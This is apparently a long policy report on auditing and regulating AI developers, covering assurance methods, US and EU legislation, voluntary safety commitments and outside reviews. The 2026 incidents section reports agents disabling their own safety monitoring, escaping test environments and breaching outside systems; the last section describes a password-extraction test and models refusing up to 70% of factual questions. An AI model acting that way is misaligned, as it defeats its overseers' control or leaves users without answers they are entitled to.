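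Insurers also care mainly about harm that leads to a claim. A large mistaken refund is easy to price, but an applicant whom the ranking software wrongly rejects will probably never find out why, and so will never sue. Insurance could therefore make companies much more careful about money and data while doing little for fairness.

### A more searching examination of one system

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a process for examining a single AI system from the first idea to daily use. It starts with a *responsibility matrix*, a table of who should be involved at each stage. The six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the people whom the system affects. The stages run from deciding what problem to solve, through collecting data and building the model, to monitoring it in use.

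The assessor finds the people who fill these roles and interviews them with prepared questions, focusing on the stages where each had the most responsibility. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

A *maturity matrix* then grades the process and outcome of each part of the work separately, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A team might have studied carefully how a new tool would fit into its colleagues' work (a good process) and still have built a tool that fits badly (a poor outcome). An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would be more likely to notice the careful study than the poor fit.

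The *report template* has four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. The others mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or follows the best current practice. A company that hides its data therefore can't pass by default. The report also recommends improvements, usually taken from the next level up in the matrix, and a later assessment can check whether the company made them.

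Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with over 1,000 employees, where they interviewed four people. Managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed it. An assessor who consulted those users at the start might have saved the firm most of the money it spent on the tool.

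The second system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, an end user, wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and people who left took some knowledge of earlier decisions with them, which is a practical reason to start assessments early.

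These findings are useful, but the trials tested only half of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they had little basis for grading outcomes. They developed the matrix partly from the first system, so the trial on that system was not a fully independent test. They interviewed no housing applicants. Their funding came partly from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.

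Six experts in AI assurance or governance also reviewed the process. Most thought it was sound, though one found it too general and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams knew the business and the system better. If so, only companies whose customers, insurers or regulators insist on the process would use it.

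### Public programmes in Singapore and the UK

Singapore's government has tried to build a market for AI testing. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that deciding what to test was a large part of the work, since general benchmarks are of little use for judging a specific application such as a hospital's summarising tool. Suitable test data rarely existed, so testers often had to create it. They learned more when they examined the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Many used another AI model to grade the answers, which saved time, but people had to check the grading carefully.

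The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test ordinary AI products and that this testing is hard to standardise. It was not designed to measure whether the products later caused less harm.

The UK began with the firms that supply AI assurance. A 2024 government study estimated that 524 firms there sold AI assurance goods or services, 84 of them specialists. The following year, the government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* identified uneven quality, a shortage of skills and auditors' limited access to information as obstacles to growth. Buyers have few ways to tell which firms are good. The government planned to bring together experts to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to certification of individual auditors. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

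### Do certificates reward paperwork?

The obvious complaint about certification is that a company can pass by writing good documents. This is partly true even of AIUC-1. Zeltser warns that some controls in its safety and society sections depend on judgement, and that companies can satisfy them with documentation alone. Kim and colleagues worry that companies could use assurance merely to appear compliant, and they include their own process in this concern.

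Defenders of certification can reply that an outsider can examine a company's processes cheaply and repeatedly. An auditor can ask a bank and a hospital many of the same questions about who approves a system and who handles complaints. Outcomes are harder to examine. To find out whether the ranking software treats applicants fairly, an auditor would need records of who applied and who was rejected, and perhaps of how well the people hired did their jobs.

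That reply is sound on cost, but it depends on the assumption that a better process leads to a better product. Kim and colleagues also rely on this assumption, and say that testing it would take long studies across several fields. Responsible Care gives some reason to doubt it, since outside certification apparently did little to reduce its members' emissions. The quarterly tests in AIUC-1 also weaken the argument from cost, because they show that outsiders can repeatedly test at least some kinds of behaviour.

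An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably most useful for ruling out companies where nobody is in charge of AI. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between two products. A buyer who cares about a particular failure should ask for test results on that failure.

No published study appears to link AI certification to fewer harms. Accredited certification is only about two years old, and simply comparing certified companies with others would mislead, since careful companies may be the most willing to seek a certificate. Kim and colleagues say a convincing study would assess some systems but not others, chosen at random, help the organisations fix the problems, and follow the results over several years. Insurers might produce useful evidence sooner, because they will see which certified agents lead to claims, but they would have to publish those figures and would need similar ones for agents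 without a certificate.

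## Audits required or carried out by government

A company that expects unwelcome findings can avoid every check described so far by staying out of the industry body, hiring no auditor and doing without a certificate. A law can require that company to undergo an audit, give the examiner the right to see records the company would rather keep private, and set penalties for hiding them or ignoring the result.

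On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told US Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He likes the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies but thinks only legislation can make all of them accept it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that signers of the September accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the accord is voluntary.

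### Private audits required by law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as subjects the laws share.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will also require them to publish frameworks, and to report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

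Neither law makes a developer hire an outside auditor. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) explain that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check what they say. They hope the disclosures will help lawmakers write better rules later, but think the state still needs to build its capacity to check them.

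Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, describes how a yearly audit could work. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor and the developer could not own stakes in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to the auditor, but could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site without taking notes. Within 30 days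 of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit mainly verifies that a developer has followed its own framework. Suppose the framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. If the auditor found that staff had skipped a model, it would have to report that, but it would not have to say whether the test itself was any good. To limit this problem, the bill has the government set minimum requirements for frameworks.

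### Licensed verifiers

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) would also judge whether the framework is good enough. IVOs were part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that they and four colleagues introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

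The Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and explain how they would measure risks, prescribe fixes and keep their methods up to date. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had recommended the right fixes and the developer had failed to make them. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems.

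The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire an IVO. The IVO would look for ways in which the developer's models, including those used only internally, could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The IVO would monitor the developer continuously and report at least every six months. For example, an IVO might report on 1 March that a developer supervises its internal agents too loosely. The government and the developer would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not get the wording softened first. The developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO its planned response, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan was enough. By 31 March the developer would have to send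 the IVO's opinion to the government and publish a redacted version of the original report.

If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. It would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill's safety standard is much vaguer than its deadlines. Under that standard, a developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that could speed up cancer research might therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have to estimate benefits as well as risks, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

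Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which also relies on IVOs but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Government examiners

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty days is about as long as the shortest AAL-1 audit, so the review would probably miss the same things. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests developers may already find the review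 hard to refuse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Act would establish CAISI in law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. The draft also includes a voluntary testing programme. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules.

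The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties.

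Testing before internal use could catch dangers like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running inside the company.

California lawmakers introduced a similar proposal, AB 1, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current threshold. A companion bill, SB 27, is more about the speed of AI development than auditing. It would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research.

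### The European Union

The American measures above concern frontier developers, but the EU's AI Act also covers ordinary products that could do serious harm, which it calls *high-risk systems*. The Act divides the checking of these systems between companies and outsiders.

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will assess its own compliance and sign a declaration of it. The same applies to most other uses on the law's high-risk list, such as credit scoring. For some biometric systems, including facial recognition, the seller needs an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, unless it has fully applied official European standards. AI in a product that is already regulated follows that product's rules, so software that reads X-rays will often need outside assessment as a medical device.

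These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, examine models and seek fines. A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks for independent outside evaluation of the models that pose the most serious risks. The code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Because evaluators are scarce, some developers may be able to use the second exception. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the law still applies to the company.

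### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Examiner | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private audit (July FRONTIER Act) | Every year, for large developers | An auditor the developer hires | Records, systems and staff, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Licensed verifier (July FRONTIER Act) | Continuous, for very large developers, with reports at least every six months | An IVO the developer hires | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Summary and redacted report | The same fines; government can suspend a model |
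| Government examiner (SAFE AI draft) | Before release or internal use | Government evaluators | From inside the company | Terms not final | Civil penalties; government can block a model |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Before sale | The company or a notified body | Technical documents, and more for a notified body | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
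| EU rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | Throughout the model's life | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The AI Office can demand documents and the model | Summaries where needed to limit risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The state laws are the only American measures that are settled. Any federal bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

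| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, never formally introduced as a whole |
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee; Trahan has put forward a revised version without Obernolte |
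| MONITOR Act | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| California AB 1 and SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Can a government keep up?

A rule that the government must test every model before it goes on sale depends on the government's ability to test them well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to examine every frontier release. If it had too few, it could delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones after a quick look.

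Supporters of IVOs say that hiring more government testers would not be enough. According to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, nobody yet knows how much testing would show that a powerful model is safe, and researchers need to develop the science quickly. Private verifiers could try different methods, and the government could license the verifiers whose methods seem to work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, but this is a problem for public and private examiners alike. A private verifier may be able to pay better and change its methods faster, but the government would still need experts who can tell a good method from a bad one to decide which verifiers to license.

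The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that direct government assessment could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. This seems right for the next few years. Even a government that could never inspect every company using AI might be able to inspect five, especially if it could pay market salaries.

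All the federal plans are slow compared with the pace of AI development. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill passed on 1 January 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, these developers could wait until the middle of 2028 to hire one, even if the department issued the first licence on the day it finished the rules. At the recent pace of major releases, a developer could release about five models by then.

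### Boeing's 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

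The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a simulator test conducted years before the crashes. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

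An IVO would be in a better position than those employees, because the developer would not control the careers of the IVO's staff. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department order a repeat assessment at any time, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These safeguards are sensible, but the developer would still choose its IVO, and the department would need some reason for suspicion before it ordered a repeat assessment.

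Putting government staff in charge would not remove the danger either. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act for it, and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with that work.

### Whom do liability shields protect?

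After a disaster, victims might sue the IVO that had assessed the model, and one lawsuit could bankrupt it. The July FRONTIER Act would therefore give licensed IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and recklessness does not meet that definition.

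This shield is very broad. If an IVO carelessly skipped a test and the model then helped criminals do $2 billion of damage to a bank, the bank could not sue the IVO. It could not sue even if the IVO had skipped the test on purpose, because the exception covers only death and injury. Brundage and colleagues wanted a narrower shield that would leave careless auditors liable. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, IVOs would be held accountable mainly by the threat of losing their licences.

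The shield does not cover developers, so the bank could still try to sue the company that built the model. A shield for developers would worry the public more. As first written in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their models. Supporters saw this as a way to attract developers to a voluntary system, but a developer could then buy legal protection from a lenient certifier. There is much less reason to offer such a reward when the law requires audits. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

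A weak federal law can also protect companies by overriding stricter state laws. The Great American AI Act would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors want one national framework, which would spare developers from following different rules in each state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then, but thinks blocking so many state laws would make it harmful overall. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

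Congress appears to have moved away from this approach. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer that passed a lenient federal review could still have to meet Illinois's requirements.

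## Whether companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces

Congress has passed none of the federal bills, so American developers still decide most of their safety practices themselves. If they reliably kept their promises, outside checking would add little. Researchers have scored companies against their promises several times since 2023. On this evidence, companies tend to keep promises that are easy to carry out and easy to see. But four leading developers have weakened one of the most demanding promises, a pledge to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

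### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included attacking their own models to find dangers, protecting the models from theft and publishing their limitations. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

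They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

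Some points took the companies no extra effort. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of those had no models that made either. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and at least ten companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The average score for preventing theft was either 17% or 23%, because the paper counts Palantir inconsistently.

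These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company can earn the security point by announcing a programme it then neglects, and gets no credit for guarding its models well if it doesn't say so publicly. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

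The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without signing. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would define intolerable levels of risk, and would not develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Four more companies joined later.

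Publishing a framework was the simplest part of the promise, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has done it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled soon after the deadline, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers. The other eight missed the deadline. Six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight missing frameworks that November. At least two of the eight companies, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had none in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

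The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to less than the Seoul text suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

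The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. They also measure how strong the written promises are, not whether companies kept them, which Stelling and colleagues found difficult to determine. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and promises worded this way are almost impossible to break.

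California can now fine a developer that violates its own safety framework up to $1 million, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possibility of a fine makes these promises somewhat more than voluntary, but also gives developers a legal reason to word them vaguely.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall safety practice. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and sent each a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators.

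| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
| What the score measures | Published evidence that companies kept their promises | Strength of the written promises | Safety practice as a whole |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
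| Median | 50% | 18% | D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The grades also partly reflect its own priorities. They take into account whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a careful company could decline to do either.

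The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. This finding is more reliable than the index's grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a public document. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

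All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot control. Their new terms are hard to reconcile with that promise. The companies changed their terms openly, which is better than breaking the pledge in secret, but a hospital or a government can't rely on a pledge that a company may rewrite when it becomes expensive to keep.

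### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

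The attack on Hugging Face in July is the most damaging example for self-regulation, because OpenAI's staff had reportedly seen the danger coming. The New York Times reported on 29 September that employees had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises the emails behind that report as showing that executives wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that executives "brushed aside" the warnings. A large company probably gets many internal warnings that come to nothing, so one case does not show how often OpenAI ignores good ones, but it does show that having worried experts on staff is not enough to prevent such an incident.

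Outsiders could have spotted part of the problem before the attack. OpenAI had already told the Future of Life Institute, in its survey answers, that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use first.

The incidents are also some evidence in the companies' favour. Much of this disclosure was probably voluntary, since California's reporting law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, or that involve a model deceiving its developer. Publishing 19 embarrassing cases is more than most industries do unprompted. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and nobody outside the company can check how many other incidents it knows about.

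### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed a new set of promises on the day the Times published its report. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are not among them. Each signer committed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
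2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The industry accord unveiled by the White House is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but it carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

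The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
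| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Its deadlines are still an improvement on 2023, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor.

It will be much harder to judge whether the audit is any good. The accord doesn't define "independent", so a firm that also sells consulting services to the developer might qualify. Auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies must hire them a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably use, and each company will write those standards itself. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the published commitments requires a public report. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without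 the public learning anything except that it had hired an auditor.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's business and let the public verify them. The accord is a little more specific than its predecessor, but it makes the same demands of OpenAI and Nvidia, even though Nvidia mainly sells chips. It is weakest on public verification. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and its text mentions possible future laws.

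### Why a careful company might give way

There is an economic reason to expect unenforced promises to weaken. A developer that tests its models thoroughly pays the whole cost but shares the benefit, because every AI company gains when the public trusts AI.

Suppose that an accident would cost six developers $50 million each in lost trust, and that any one of them could prevent it by spending $100 million on testing. The tests would save the six developers $300 million in total, but the one that paid for them would save only $50 million and so end up $50 million worse off. It would lose even more if a rival won its customers while it was testing. These figures leave out the harm the accident would do to other people.

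*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this argument to frontier developers. Rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, and once one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. The new pause terms fit this prediction well. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards slip across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

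The developers reasonably argue that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if many companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. The condition is sensible, but it weakens the case for self-regulation because such a pause would need outside checks from the first day.

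### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

Defenders of voluntary promises can reply that companies do not share the losses from an accident equally. OpenAI, unlike its rivals, faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to pay for its own accidents has a selfish reason to prevent them, even if nobody enforces its promises.

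The threat of lawsuits probably makes developers more careful, but Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case still have to persuade a court that the company is responsible for what its agents did on their own. Liability is also a form of enforcement, so this argument supports giving courts more power at least as much as it supports trusting companies.

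Reputation also has some effect. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public scoring, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest AI Safety Index, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the survey. Public grades seem likely to work best on companies that already care about them.

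The companies in the White House study did well at describing their models but badly at showing that they had protected them from theft. This may be because customers reward safety that they can see. Businesses choosing an AI assistant will read about what it can do, but few ask who can copy the model from the developer's servers.

The best argument for voluntary promises is flexibility. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different methods, use the same approach in several countries and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. This matters because nobody yet knows which tests work, and a law could easily require the wrong one. But flexibility is a poor reason to drop a promise to stop if a model fails a test for biological weapons, because a company can replace an outdated test and still keep the promise.

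### What record would settle the question

The existing scores can't show whether promises change behaviour, because they rely on what companies choose to publish and lack a good comparison. A better record would start with promises specific enough that a breach would be clear, such as "we will not use a new model internally until an outside team has tested it for hacking". After six months, companies would report what they had done, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and they would explain every change to a promise's wording, as Stelling and colleagues would like. Someone with access to internal records would then have to check the reports.

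The most informative cases would be those in which keeping a promise hurt the company's business. If a model failed a safety test shortly before its planned launch, and records showed that the developer delayed the launch for months while a rival went ahead, that would be better evidence for self-regulation than any number of published frameworks. A few such cases at different companies would be a serious argument for letting companies regulate themselves. The record should also include cases in which staff raised an alarm and managers overruled them, whether or not an accident followed.

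Researchers could use the accord as a small test of this kind by comparing the six signers with Microsoft and Amazon before and after January 2027, and counting how many auditors found a fault that the company then fixed. Eight companies are too few for firm conclusions, and they chose whether to sign, which was also a problem in the studies of Responsible Care. The comparison would also require the companies to publish what their auditors found.

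## What outside reviewers of AI companies have found

Only a handful of published outside reviews describe in enough detail what the reviewers saw and what the company did next. Most come from METR, the non-profit that ran the 2026 pilot at four developers. Reviewers have sometimes found things that company staff missed. More often, they agreed with a company's conclusion but thought its reasons were weaker than the company believed.

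### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* dates the work to June and early July. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on 27 August. Each seems to have paid its own costs.

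OpenAI (2025) had modest access to Claude, testing it through a public interface. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's staff could read the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, but a public interface does not show how Anthropic trained a model or decided to release it.

In one of OpenAI's tests, staff hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did less well on factual questions that they had to answer without looking anything up. They refused as many as 70% of them, which kept their error rate low but left users without an answer. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did but made up more information.

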